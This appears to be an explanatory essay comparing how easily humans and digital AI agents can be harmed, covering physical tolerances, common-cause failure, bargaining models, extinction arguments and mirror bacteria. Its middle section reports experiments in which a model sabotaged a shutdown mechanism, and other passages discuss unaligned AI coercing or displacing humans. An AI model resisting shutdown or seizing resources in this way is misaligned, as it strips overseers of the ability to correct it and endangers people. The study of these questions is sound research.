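# Are biological humans easier to harm than digital AI agents?

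## What is being compared, and why it matters

Humans need breathable air, water, food and mild temperatures. They are at risk of infection all their lives, and nearly all of them live on the same planet. A digital agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues goals and exists as software running on computers. It does not breathe or eat, and its operators can copy it like any other file. But it stops running without electricity, and it needs advanced chips that somebody has to manufacture, install and replace. Which of the two is easier to harm matters for any forecast in which they come into conflict, or in which some AI systems try to protect people from other AI systems.

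Most digital agents today run on language models. A developer trains such a model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model's output is good. The final numbers, which are stored in a file, are called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. These computers are usually in data centres, large buildings full of servers with their own power and cooling equipment. Each running copy of the model is called an instance and has its own working memory of the conversation or task so far. One set of weights can be used to run a very large number of instances at once. An instance has no body in the ordinary sense. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a single conversation can move between many chips in data centres on several continents.

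An aligned AI tries to do what its human principals (the people it acts for) want. An unaligned AI has goals of its own that do not include human welfare. It might harm people without being hostile to them, because they are in its way or own things that would help it.

### The argument from symmetry

The comparison became important because of an argument that humans might compete successfully even if some unaligned AI exists. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) named the central claim in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The claim is roughly that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins it a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources, such as money, computing power and political position, that the holder can later use for almost any purpose. For example,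 if an unaligned AI would get ahead by investing well and building factories, humans with aligned AI can do the same.

"Stealing" here means copying. The word comes from board game theory, where it names a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. In such a game, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move and then copy the second player's winning strategy.

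Christiano drew on earlier work by the researcher Jessica Taylor. In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, Taylor argued that the human share of the universe's resources will roughly match the human share of power when space colonisation begins, unless something like a severe nuclear winter ruins everyone's chances first. An aligned AI can protect that share by imitating others, even without knowing what is coming. Taylor's example is a world in which the sun will turn either green or blue, and people disagree about which. If 60% of the solar panels people buy absorb green light, the AI spends 60% of its user's panel budget on green panels and 40% on blue. The user then produces the same percentage of the world's energy under either sun.

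Taylor turned the idea into a theorem in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action and receives a non-negative share of a total fixed at 1. The shares depend on the players' actions and on an unknown feature of the world, x. Taylor's game is also symmetric, which means that players who swap actions also swap shares. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and knows the policy of the players outside it. Taylor proved that the coalition can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever x is.

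In the proof, the coalition divides itself into k − 1 teams, each as large as the group outside, and lets any leftover players do as they like. Each team then draws its actions independently from the outsiders' policy. The outsiders and these teams make k groups that behave the same way, so by symmetry each expects the same share. The k shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the outsiders expect at most 1/k, and the coalition gets the rest.

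When k is 100, the result is the case Christiano discusses, in which humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. If the humans form 99 groups, each as effective at gaining influence as the AI, they should end up with 99% of the influence.

This guarantee gives the majority only a share in proportion to its size, and that share rises in steps. A commenter on Taylor's post noted that a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players may be unable to get more than half. A minority gets no useful guarantee, because Taylor also constructed symmetric games in which any majority can take almost everything. So the argument is reassuring only if humans and their aligned AI start out with most of the power.

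The condition that matters here is symmetry, which requires that if two players swap actions, their shares swap too. Suppose one available action is to release a dangerous pathogen. If an unaligned AI releases it, its human rivals fall ill. If a human group does the same, other humans fall ill but the AI's servers keep running. The shares don't swap, so the theorem no longer applies. The asymmetry could also favour humans. A weapon that wrecked the electronics in every data centre might leave the people who used it cold and hungry, but alive.

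Taylor saw a general form of this difficulty. The best way to gain resources depends on an agent's situation, such as its location, so copying a rival means copying how the rival turns its situation into a plan. Taylor thought it was far from obvious how to do that. Having a body that needs air is also part of an agent's situation, and it makes copying a rival without one harder. The unit-sum condition is also doubtful here, because pathogens and bombs destroy value instead of transferring it to someone else.

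Christiano himself listed human fragility among the ways the assumption could fail, so none of this refutes him. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected in the comments that the word "assumption" was misleading and that it looked more like a research goal. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, and agreed that the research goal deserved a better name. Dai also asked whether people were using the phrase for two different claims. The narrow claim is about flexible influence, and the broader one adds that holding such influence would lead to an acceptable outcome. Because humans are vulnerable, the first claim could hold while the second fails. An aligned AI could, in principle, keep 99% of the world's influence on behalf of principals most of whom had died.

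### What there is to harm

On the human side, the smallest unit is a single body. The larger units are populations, such as a town or a country, and the species, which survives as long as enough people remain to have and raise children. Another unit is culture, meaning the knowledge, institutions and skills that a population carries. A species can survive the loss of much of its culture. For example, a few thousand survivors of a catastrophe might include nobody who knew how to make an antibiotic or run a power station.

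The smallest unit on the digital side is a running instance. It runs from a set of weights, which belongs to a family of models made up of one developer's earlier versions, specialised variants and successors. All of these depend on chip factories, power stations and data centres, and on the people who keep them working.

Which of these counts as "the agent" is an open question. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that trained models on five different answers to what the word "I" refers to, including the weights, the instance and the model family. Each answer came with its own criteria for persisting and for ceasing to exist. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent places to draw the boundary, including around the persona, the character that a model presents. In the abstract of a talk at Caltech, the philosopher David Chalmers argues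 that chatbot users are dealing with something bound to the memory thread of one conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware.

The answer to the main question depends on what is being compared. Suppose an operator deletes an instance halfway through a job. The instance's working memory is lost, including anything it had worked out but not yet saved, but the operator can start another instance from the same weights and give it the same job. If a person dies halfway through a job, someone else may finish the work, but nobody can restart that person from a file.

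Companies already treat the two levels differently. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Retiring a model in this way does not harm its weights. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired that model on January 5, 2026, and it remains available to paying users.

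Whether ending a conversation harms an AI agent depends on whether its goals are shared across the model's instances or specific to that conversation. Arbel and colleagues reason that if all instances share the same goals, ending one conversation does not shut the agent down, because other instances continue. If each thread instead takes its own goals from its user, ending the thread ends that agent, even though the model's weights remain stored. They also cite experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, resistance increased in those that already showed it. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern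 to their copies. That may be right, but the added wording also makes the prompt more dramatic, which can by itself change a language model's behaviour.

The unit matters just as much for people. A death is total for the person who dies but makes no measurable difference to a species of more than eight billion. It is therefore unfair to compare a single person with a weights file that has copies in a dozen places, or all of humanity with one server. A fairer comparison matches an instance with a person, and the chip and power industries with the farms and water systems that keep people alive. This is imperfect because humans have nothing that corresponds to weights. A person's DNA survives in a frozen sample but does not contain anything the person learned.

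### Disabling, coercing, eliminating

"Harm" can also mean either disabling or, more severely, eliminating. Disabling people or machines means stopping them from acting for a while, as a bad epidemic does to a workforce or a power cut does to a data centre. Eliminating them means leaving nothing from which they could come back. For humans, that means killing everyone, or so many that the survivors die out. For a digital agent, it means destroying every copy of the weights, or permanently destroying every machine able to run them. Eliminating either humans or digital agents takes far more than disabling them. For example, a week without power stops a data centre completely but need not erase any weights. Yet disabling may be enough to settle who controls the future. If Taylor is right that long-run shares follow the balance of power when space colonisation begins, a party that is out of action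 then can lose nearly everything even if it survives.

Coercion lies between the two. The weaker party gives something up to avoid a threatened harm that may never happen. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this as bargaining over one unit of resources, where humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources at s = 1, for a payoff of about 0.63. If bargaining fails, they lose a fraction δ of that.

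Mohseni proves that the human share of the agreement never rises as δ rises. An AI that does not care about people and holds nearly all the bargaining power needs to offer them only slightly more than they would have after a breakdown, unless it still depends on human work and must offer more to keep that work going. If δ is 0.8, humans end up with a payoff of about 0.13, one-fifth of what they had before AI existed. This happens without violence, and both sides still prefer the agreement to having none.

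Humans gain the same kind of leverage when the AI is vulnerable. Let γ be the fraction of its potential output that the AI would lose in a conflict. Mohseni shows that if the AI neither needs people nor cares about them, a deal can leave humans better off than they were before AI only if γ is larger than the share of resources that restores their old standard of living. With the payoff formula above, that share is 1/s. So if AI has made resources ten times as productive, humans could live as well as before on a tenth of them, but a deal that leaves them better off is possible only if the AI would lose more than a tenth of its potential output in a conflict.

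Mohseni assumes the sizes of δ and γ and does not estimate them. Physical fragility contributes to δ, but so do nonviolent losses, such as being unable to outbid an AI for land and energy. Mohseni also grants that δ would be zero if an AI could get all it wanted without affecting anything that humans have. Still, in the model a party that is easy to hurt gets worse terms in peacetime, so the comparison matters even to someone who thinks extermination is far-fetched.

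### The parts of vulnerability

People and machines can be vulnerable in different ways, so a single overall comparison would be too coarse. Five of these ways need to be compared separately.

Tolerance is the range of physical conditions, such as temperature, air pressure, oxygen and radiation, in which a single body or machine keeps working. Common-cause failure occurs when one event or flaw disables a whole group of units at once, so that their number gives little protection. A contagious disease can do this to people. If a thousand copies of a program share a security hole, an attacker who knows about it can attack them all almost as easily as one.

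Dependence covers what a person or machine needs a continuing supply of from outside, and how long each can last without it. People depend on food and clean water, while digital agents depend on electricity, spare parts and, at present, human technicians. A self-sufficient AI, one with enough robots and industry to maintain and expand itself if no humans were left, would not need the technicians. Recovery time is how long a population or system takes to regain its former size and function after a loss. Human populations recover by having and raising children. A digital agent can be restored from a backup if there are working machines to run it.

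Dispersal means spreading people or machines over separate places so that one event cannot reach them all. It protects against dangers confined to one place, such as an earthquake or a bomb. Distance alone does much less against a flaw that every copy shares, or an infection that people carry with them as they disperse.

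## The conditions that kill people and the conditions that stop computers

Machines tolerate a wider range of most conditions than people do. Computer chips need no oxygen or food, and they withstand doses of radiation that would kill a person. Heat, altitude and dirty air are exceptions, because manufacturers design the servers that run large AI models for clean, cool buildings at low altitude. Some weather that stops a data centre is only unpleasant for a healthy adult outside.

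The published limits for people come from research into the point at which someone dies or can no longer hold a steady body temperature, while a server's limits describe the conditions in which its manufacturer expects it to work reliably. Exceeding a person's limits can be fatal, but a server that gets too hot normally slows down or switches itself off, and its owner can turn it on again once the room has cooled.

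### Oxygen, pressure and clean air

Air is about 21% oxygen. The US workplace safety regulator treats anything below 19.5% as too little, and at around 5% a person falls unconscious within a minute and soon dies. Thin air also brings less oxygen with each breath. The highest permanent town, La Rinconada in Peru, lies at about 5,100 metres, where the air pressure is a little over half that at sea level. At about 19 kilometres, the pressure is so low that water boils at body temperature, and nobody survives without a pressurised suit or cabin.

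Computers don't need oxygen, and over time it helps to corrode their metal parts. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off the Orkney Islands. The container was filled with dry nitrogen instead of air, so a person inside would have suffocated within minutes. Microsoft reported in 2020 that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land.

Thin air is more of a problem. Lenovo's *Environmental specifications* for a current AI rack, a cabinet full of connected servers, give a maximum altitude of 1,524 metres. That is slightly lower than Denver, at about 1,600 metres, and less than a third of the altitude of La Rinconada. Fans have to move a larger volume of thin air to carry away the same heat, so Lenovo also lowers the highest permitted air temperature by 1 °C for every 300 metres of altitude. A rack might well run in Denver anyway, and a manufacturer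 could design one for the Andes.

Dirty air wears servers out. ASHRAE's *Completed Research RP 1755* (2020), from the American engineering society for heating and air conditioning, gives limits for how quickly data-centre air may corrode metal. Over 30 days, corrosion should stay thinner than 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) on copper and 20 on silver. The society was concerned because servers were failing more often where the air contained sulphur gases. ASHRAE's *Gaseous and particulate contamination limits for data centers* describes the two most common faults: corrosion creeping across copper on circuit boards and corrosion of silver parts. Dust matters as well, so ASHRAE (2009) recommends filtering both the air entering a data centre and the air already inside. Lenovo's *Particulate contamination* sets the same corrosion limits for an enclosure that holds AI servers.

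Hydrogen sulphide kills people at several hundred parts per million, but it can corrode a circuit board over months at a few parts per billion, a level people can just about smell. Carbon monoxide and nerve agents kill people quickly but leave servers running. An attacker who wanted fast results would therefore find it much easier to poison people than servers.

### Heat and humidity

A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat, and dies if too much of it stays in the body. In hot weather, most of that heat has to leave through the evaporation of sweat, which is slower in humid air. The wet-bulb temperature accounts for both heat and humidity. It is measured by a thermometer with a wet cloth around its bulb and air blowing past. In dry air, evaporation cools the cloth well below the air temperature. At 100% humidity, the wet-bulb and air temperatures are equal.

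Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, used physics to derive a limit on the heat people can tolerate. The body's core stays near 37 °C. Skin has to be cooler than the core for heat to flow outwards, and under normal conditions it stays at or below 35 °C. Evaporation and conduction cannot cool wet skin if the surrounding wet-bulb temperature is higher than the skin's temperature. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, a person therefore heats up no matter how much they sweat. Sherwood and Huber thought people could endure this for only a few hours. The limit is generous because it assumes someone who is naked, soaked with water, out of the sun, at rest and in a gale.

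Vecellio and colleagues (2022) tested the 35 °C wet-bulb threshold on people in *Evaluating the 35C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*. According to Penn State's *Humans can't endure temperatures and humidities as high as previously thought*, 24 volunteers aged 18 to 34 each swallowed a tiny radio thermometer and entered a climate chamber. They walked slowly or cycled lightly while the researchers gradually raised either the temperature or the humidity, until their bodies could no longer hold a stable core temperature. Every volunteer reached that point at a wet-bulb temperature below 35 °C. In humid air at 36 to 40 °C, the average was 30.55 °C. In hot, dry air, it happened at wet-bulb temperatures of 25 to 28 °C, because skin gained heat from the air faster than sweat could remove it.

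At these thresholds the body begins to store heat, which can happen long before death. *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation* (Meade, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast the heat builds up in 12 volunteers. Their thresholds averaged about 32.3 °C wet-bulb, and each person then spent up to nine hours in conditions slightly above or below their own threshold. At about 33.7 °C, core temperature climbed steadily and was projected to reach 40.2 °C, a level associated with heat stroke, within 10 hours. At about 30.9 °C it still rose, but was projected to take more than a day to reach that level.

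Researchers cannot continue such an experiment until someone dies, so they estimate the fatal limit with models. Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023), in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, calculated when core temperature would reach 43 °C, at which heat stroke is almost always fatal. At 50% humidity, a young woman resting in the shade could survive six hours at up to 43.3 °C, and a woman over 65 at up to 42.1 °C. At 25% humidity, the limits were 49.9 °C and 45.4 °C. In very humid air, they were close to Sherwood and Huber's limit. The exact figure is still disputed. Lu and Romps (2023), in *Is a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C the correct threshold for human survivability?*, concluded that a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C is above the limit for staying healthy but below the limit for survival.

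Real heatwaves have killed people at much lower values. *The existential risk space of climate change* mentions deaths at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C in Europe in 2003 and Russia in 2010. Many heat deaths come from heart or kidney failure, which Vanos and colleagues did not model, and many people are frailer than the women they simulated.

Lenovo rates its AI rack for air at 10 to 35 °C and 20 to 80% humidity. Nvidia gives the same ranges for its DGX B200, a server with eight AI chips. For boards with Nvidia's GB200 chips, Lenovo allows 5 to 40 °C at low altitude. If Vanos and colleagues are right, a healthy 70-year-old resting in the shade could survive six hours above 35 °C at any humidity the AI rack is rated for. This comparison slightly understates what the rack can withstand, because 35 °C is its limit for working reliably day after day. But the people in Vecellio's chamber could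 also hold their core temperature steady in air hotter than 35 °C, as long as it was not too humid.

Chips themselves run much hotter than this, but the difficulty is removing their heat. A DGX B200 gives off 48,794 British thermal units an hour, or about 14,300 watts, as much as 143 resting people, and needs 44 cubic metres of air blown through it every minute. In a closed room with 100 cubic metres of air and no cooling, one such server would heat the air from 20 °C to 35 °C in about two minutes if the walls and furniture absorbed no heat. In practice they would slow the warming, though a data centre also has many servers producing heat.

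This is why data centres can fail in weather that most people survive. On 19 July 2022, the United Kingdom recorded a temperature above 40 °C for the first time. Cooling systems failed in London data centres used by Google and Oracle, and both companies shut down equipment. That September, extreme heat disabled Twitter's entire data centre in Sacramento, California. Such heat also kills people, most of them old or ill, but nearly everyone in both cities survived.

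These failures depend heavily on design. Lenovo's rack sends most of its heat into circulating water, which can enter at up to 45 °C if it flows at 177 litres a minute, compared with 59 litres a minute at 25 °C. Water at 45 °C can lose heat even to desert air, so operators who expect hot weather can build for it. Human sweating can't be redesigned in this way. Servers can also survive conditions in which they can't run. Lenovo allows the rack to be stored at anything from −40 to 70 °C when it is switched off and drained. People have no equivalent state, and a few hours at 70 °C would kill anyone.

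### Water and food

People usually die within a few days without water but last much longer without food. In the 1981 Irish hunger strike, ten prisoners died after 46 to 73 days. Contaminated water or food can also kill people who have plenty of both. A server needs no food or water, since any water that cools it only carries heat and can be replaced by another suitable fluid. But a starving person can live off body fat and go on thinking and talking for weeks, while a server without a battery stops as soon as it loses power.

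### Radiation

Chips have their clearest advantage over humans in withstanding ionising radiation. Absorbed dose is measured in gray, and one gray equals 100 rad, an older unit that engineers still use. Regulators often give human doses in sieverts, which adjust for how much biological damage each type of radiation does. For gamma rays, a dose has the same value in gray and sieverts.

A dose of about 4 to 5 gray, received over a short time, kills roughly half of the people exposed if they get little treatment. NRC's *Lethal dose (LD)*, from the US nuclear regulator, gives 4 to 5 sieverts for deaths within 30 days. PNNL's *Health Impacts from Acute Radiation Exposure* (2003), from a US national laboratory, gives about 4.5 gray for deaths within 60 days. CDC's *Acute Radiation Syndrome*, a guide for doctors from the US public health agency, gives a wider range of 2.5 to 5 gray, and about 10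 gray as the dose that kills everyone. At the lower of these doses, the main cause of death is damage to the bone marrow, which stops replacing blood cells. Infection and bleeding follow, though the patient may feel well for weeks first.

Google hopes to put data centres in orbit under a plan called Project Suncatcher, so it has tested its AI chips against radiation. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, fired protons at running Trillium chips. The high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor, first behaved irregularly in stress tests after 20 gray. One chip received 150 gray, the highest dose in the tests, which caused no permanent failure. That dose is more than 30 times the one that kills half of untreated people.

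| Dose in gray | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0.14–0.2 | One silent calculation error per chip, on average |
| 0.44 | One uncorrectable memory error per chip, on average |
| 2.5–5 | Death of about half the people exposed, within 60 days |
| 4–4.5 | One crash of the host computer due to its memory (4) or its processor (4.5), on average |
| 10 | Death of nearly everyone exposed |
| 20 | First irregularities in high-bandwidth memory under stress tests |
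| 150 | No permanent failure of the chip; highest dose tested |

Errors begin far below the dose that destroys a chip because a single particle can cause one, whereas permanent damage builds up over time. Radiation gradually leaves electric charge trapped in the chip's insulating layers, until its transistors no longer switch properly. An error can occur when one proton hits a sensitive spot and releases enough charge to turn a stored 0 into a 1. The first proton is as likely to do this as the millionth, though most miss or do no harm. Based on figures from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, about 130 million protons cross each square centimetre of the chip for every silent error, in which the computer continues with a wrong number and reports no fault.

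A chip that kept working through 4.5 gray would therefore make about 26 silent errors and 10 uncorrectable memory errors, and its host computer would crash about twice. In the first hour after the exposure, the person might be functioning better than the computer. But the computer can restart, load undamaged weights and keep running, while the person has about a 50% chance of dying within two months.

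Errors are a bigger problem for large groups of chips. If 10,000 chips each absorbed 0.01 gray, a dose too small to make anyone ill, together they would make nearly 600 silent errors. A single wrong number rarely matters when a model is answering a question, but errors during training can be copied into later calculations. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect of these errors on training needs more study.

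The human figures are for gamma rays and similar radiation, while Google tested its chips with protons. According to the CDC guide, protons harm people at lower doses than gamma rays do, so using protons for both would probably widen the gap between people and chips. But data centres also depend on technicians, who currently replace failed chips by hand, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention. After a nuclear accident, the radiation at a data centre might be too strong for technicians to enter, even if the chips could survive it for years. Nuclear explosions can also damage electronics through electromagnetic pulses.

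### Space probes and data centres

The toughest machines can make AI seem tougher than it is. NASA's Perseverance rover has worked on Mars since 2021, in thin carbon dioxide and bitter cold. Its main processor can withstand at least 2,000 gray of radiation, but it is a hardened version of a chip from the late 1990s and has 256 megabytes of working memory. The rover could not run a large modern language model, because the weights alone take up hundreds of gigabytes.

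The gap comes from engineering priorities. Designers of probes accept old, slow chips because nobody can repair a probe, whereas designers of data centres want the most computing per dollar and assume that the machines will have a building to protect them and staff to maintain them. Google's results suggest that current AI chips could take more radiation than they ever receive on the ground, though a complete system would still have to get rid of its heat and replace broken parts.

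An AI could also act in conditions its servers couldn't tolerate, by running in a cool building and controlling rugged robots in the desert or on the seabed. Losing the building would still stop the whole system, unless the robots carried their own models or another building took over.

### The Human Fragility Argument

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger base an argument about extinction on this difference in tolerance. They first define an AI system or technology as prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, farming and industry included, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try. A prepotent system need not be smarter than people at everything. It might become prepotent by out-researching all human scientists,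 copying itself too fast for anyone to respond, or persuading nations to hand over their resources.

Critch and Krueger's first premise is that people can live in a narrower range of physical conditions than machines can operate in. They list oxygen, liquid water, the absence of poisons, radiation, air pressure, temperature and digestible food, but give no figures. The figures above support the premise on most of these, although today's AI servers are more sensitive to heat and altitude than Mars rovers are.

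Critch and Krueger then add that prepotent AI would, by definition, change the Earth globally and unstoppably. The changes might be harmless at first, but many kinds of change, if they continued for long enough, would push at least one of the conditions outside the range people can survive. Any particular way of dying out is unlikely, but there are so many ways that the chance of some fatal change could be high. They conclude that prepotent AI is likely to make the Earth unsurvivable unless someone tries to prevent this. They compare an arbitrary system of this kind to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be deadly to humans.

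The argument is weakest where it moves from what is possible to what is probable. Suppose that each of the seven conditions on the list independently has a 50% chance of staying within safe limits. People then survive in fewer than 1% of cases. If the chance for each condition is 90%, they survive in 48% of cases, and if it is 99%, in 93%. The result depends heavily on these percentages, and counting possible states of the Earth is not a way to find them. The conditions also aren't independent. For example, a change that killed most plants would affect both food and oxygen.

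Powerful agents choose states that serve their goals rather than choosing at random. Most ways of rearranging a house's bricks would leave it uninhabitable, but builders renovating a house nearly always keep it habitable because their customers want to live in it. If the builders have come to take the bricks, the residents lose their home. Whether a powerful AI would harm people therefore depends on what it is for, or what it ends up pursuing, which we cannot infer from human fragility alone.

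Critch and Krueger largely accept this. They write that the risk depends on the distribution from which the AI is drawn, which in turn depends on how much effort people put into safety. They decline to estimate it. Their conclusion applies to a system that nobody has tried to make safe, and no company would knowingly release such a system. But people might try and fail, and Critch and Krueger say it is hard to tell how much risk remains without a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity safe.

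Another argument reaches the same conclusion without any random draw, using a claim about what AI would want instead of a claim about how many states are deadly. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the most likely result of rushing into smarter-than-human AI is that it consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some goal, and people die as a side effect.

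An AI's industry could kill people as a side effect by heating the planet. Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, and humanity currently uses about 20 trillion watts. If an AI ran nuclear-powered factories and computers that released 400 times as much heat, the planet would eventually warm by about 12 °C, based on a typical estimate of how strongly the climate responds. Sherwood and Huber calculated that 11 to 12 °C of warming would bring wet-bulb temperatures above 35 °C to the places where most people now live. An industry that doubled every year would grow 400-fold in under nine years. This could happen without anyone wanting people dead, but someone or something would have to want that much industry and care little about the consequences.

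The physical needs of computers may give people some protection. An AI that runs on current hardware has reasons to avoid a hot, dusty or corrosive planet, and the factories that make its chips need far cleaner air than data centres do. For now, then, some changes that would hurt people would also hurt the AI. The protection is only partial, because chips don't need oxygen, crops or drinkable water. It may also be temporary. Servers and factories need suitable conditions only inside their buildings, and engineers can redesign them in a few years, whereas human bodies will have roughly the same limits in a century.

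People can control conditions inside walls as well. They already live in climates that would otherwise kill them, and they visit the seabed and space in vessels that carry their own air. *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* argues that a single survival limit for heat can exaggerate the danger because it ignores protective technology. Similarly, some people might survive in shelters even if nobody could survive outdoors. That weakens the claim that most states of the Earth would end the species, though billions of people would have no shelter. The survivors would also need their machines to keep running. Sherwood and Huber noted that if people relied on air conditioning to stay alive, power failures would become life-threatening. In Critch and Krueger's scenario, survivors would depend on such machines while an AI changed the world around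 them and they could not stop it.

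## Disease among people and shared flaws among AI copies

The limits of a single body or server matter less when there are many others. A company that loses one data centre to a heatwave can move its work to another, and a town carries on when one resident dies. The others give less protection if they tend to fail together.

Suppose a company runs an AI model at n sites, and each site has a probability p of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the probability that all the sites fail in the same year is pⁿ. With three sites and p = 0.1, that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Now add a shared cause, such as a bad software update that goes to every site. It has a probability c of occurring, and it disables all the sites when it does. The probability of losing everything becomes:

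c + (1 − c)pⁿ

The first term covers the years in which the shared cause strikes, and the rest covers the years in which it doesn't but all the sites happen to fail anyway. If c is 0.05, the total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, which is about 51 times the 0.001 chance of total loss without a shared cause.

Adding sites hardly helps. Ten independent sites would all fail together about once in ten billion years, but with the shared cause the probability stays at 0.05 a year. Reducing c to 0.01 lowers that probability to about 0.011, even with only three sites. The formula is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every unit, and few do. An epidemic that reaches every town still leaves survivors in each, so c is much smaller if failure means that everyone dies than if it means that every town is disrupted at once.

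### Why one pathogen can reach so many people

People's cells are so alike that a virus able to infect one person can usually infect most others. People have to meet to work, trade and raise children, and many infections spread before the carrier feels ill. By the time doctors recognise a new disease, travellers may already have taken it abroad. Doctors first identified covid-19 in December 2019, and by 11 March 2020 it had reached 114 countries.

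Immunity and isolation both limit the spread of disease, but isolation can also keep people from becoming immune. Measles reached the Faroe Islands in 1846 after 65 years without a case, and infected about 6,000 of the 7,800 inhabitants within months. The Danish doctor Peter Panum found that none of the old people who had caught it in 1781 fell ill again, but isolation had left almost nobody under 65 immune. Isolation works better when it lasts until the danger has passed. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept ships in quarantine, and the territory had no deaths from the influenza pandemic. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where a ship landed infected passengers, about a fifth of the population died.

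Genetic variation also gives some protection. About 1% of people of northern European descent inherit two copies of a gene variant that makes them resistant to most strains of HIV. Clones lack this variation. In the 1840s, many Irish families lived on a single kind of potato, the Lumper. Farmers grew it by planting pieces of the previous crop, so the plants were genetically almost identical. Potato blight destroyed much of the harvest for several years, and about a million people died in the famine.

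A pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to spread. Australia released a virus in 1950 to control its rabbits, and the original strain killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become dominant, because infected rabbits that lived longer spread the virus to more others. But death limits spread only if it comes before most transmission. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, and they can spread it for years before they die. Milder strains also take time to evolve, so they can't be counted on to limit deaths in the first year of an outbreak.

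### Mirror bacteria

Several of these limits might fail against mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about them in *Science*. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same forms: its DNA is made of right-handed building blocks and its proteins of left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it proceeds in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Scientists might one day build one in a laboratory.

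Immune cells detect bacteria mainly through molecules whose shapes fit together. A mirror bacterium's molecules would mostly not fit, much as a right hand does not fit a left glove. Adamala and colleagues therefore expect a weak immune response, including weak antibody production. The viruses and many of the predators that limit ordinary bacteria would probably not affect mirror bacteria either. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

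Such an organism would come unusually close to the shared cause in the formula. Genetic variation would offer little help, because all people, and the crops and animals they eat, are built from molecules of the same handedness. If the organism could also live in soil and water, killing its hosts might not stop it. A skin fungus that infects hundreds of amphibian species is a partial precedent. Biologists blame it for the presumed extinction of 90 of them.

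The biochemist David Perrin doubts that the danger is this great. He told BBC Science Focus for *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that the evidence for immune evasion was not strong, because short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work, and thinks drug-resistant natural pathogens are probably more dangerous. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* partly supports him, noting that some natural bacteria have coats that contain mirror-image building blocks, and that mammals can make antibodies against these. But according to the article, the body probably could not produce immune responses that depend on cutting up an invader's proteins, and relying on the remaining responses would probably not be ideal.

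Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, agree with Perrin that some existing antibiotics should still kill mirror bacteria. The simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* suggest that others would bind less well. Cooper and Sweere are more worried about clearing the infection, because antibiotics usually need the immune system's help to do so. They compare a mirror infection to two inherited disorders that each disable part of the immune system. The disorders kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables.

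New modelling described in Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* suggests that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. If so, the threat to whole ecosystems is smaller, but mirror cells might still harm a patient. Cooper and Sweere point out that even slow growth can become dangerous if the body removes almost none of the cells. All the evidence on either side comes from mirror molecules, models and analogies. Settling the question would require making the organism, which the warning was meant to prevent.

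There may be time to act. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that mirror life could be ten to 30 years away, and BBC Science Focus reported that no group was known to be actively trying to create it. Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they are safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Scientists, funders and policymakers later signed a similar statement, which Think Global Health quotes.

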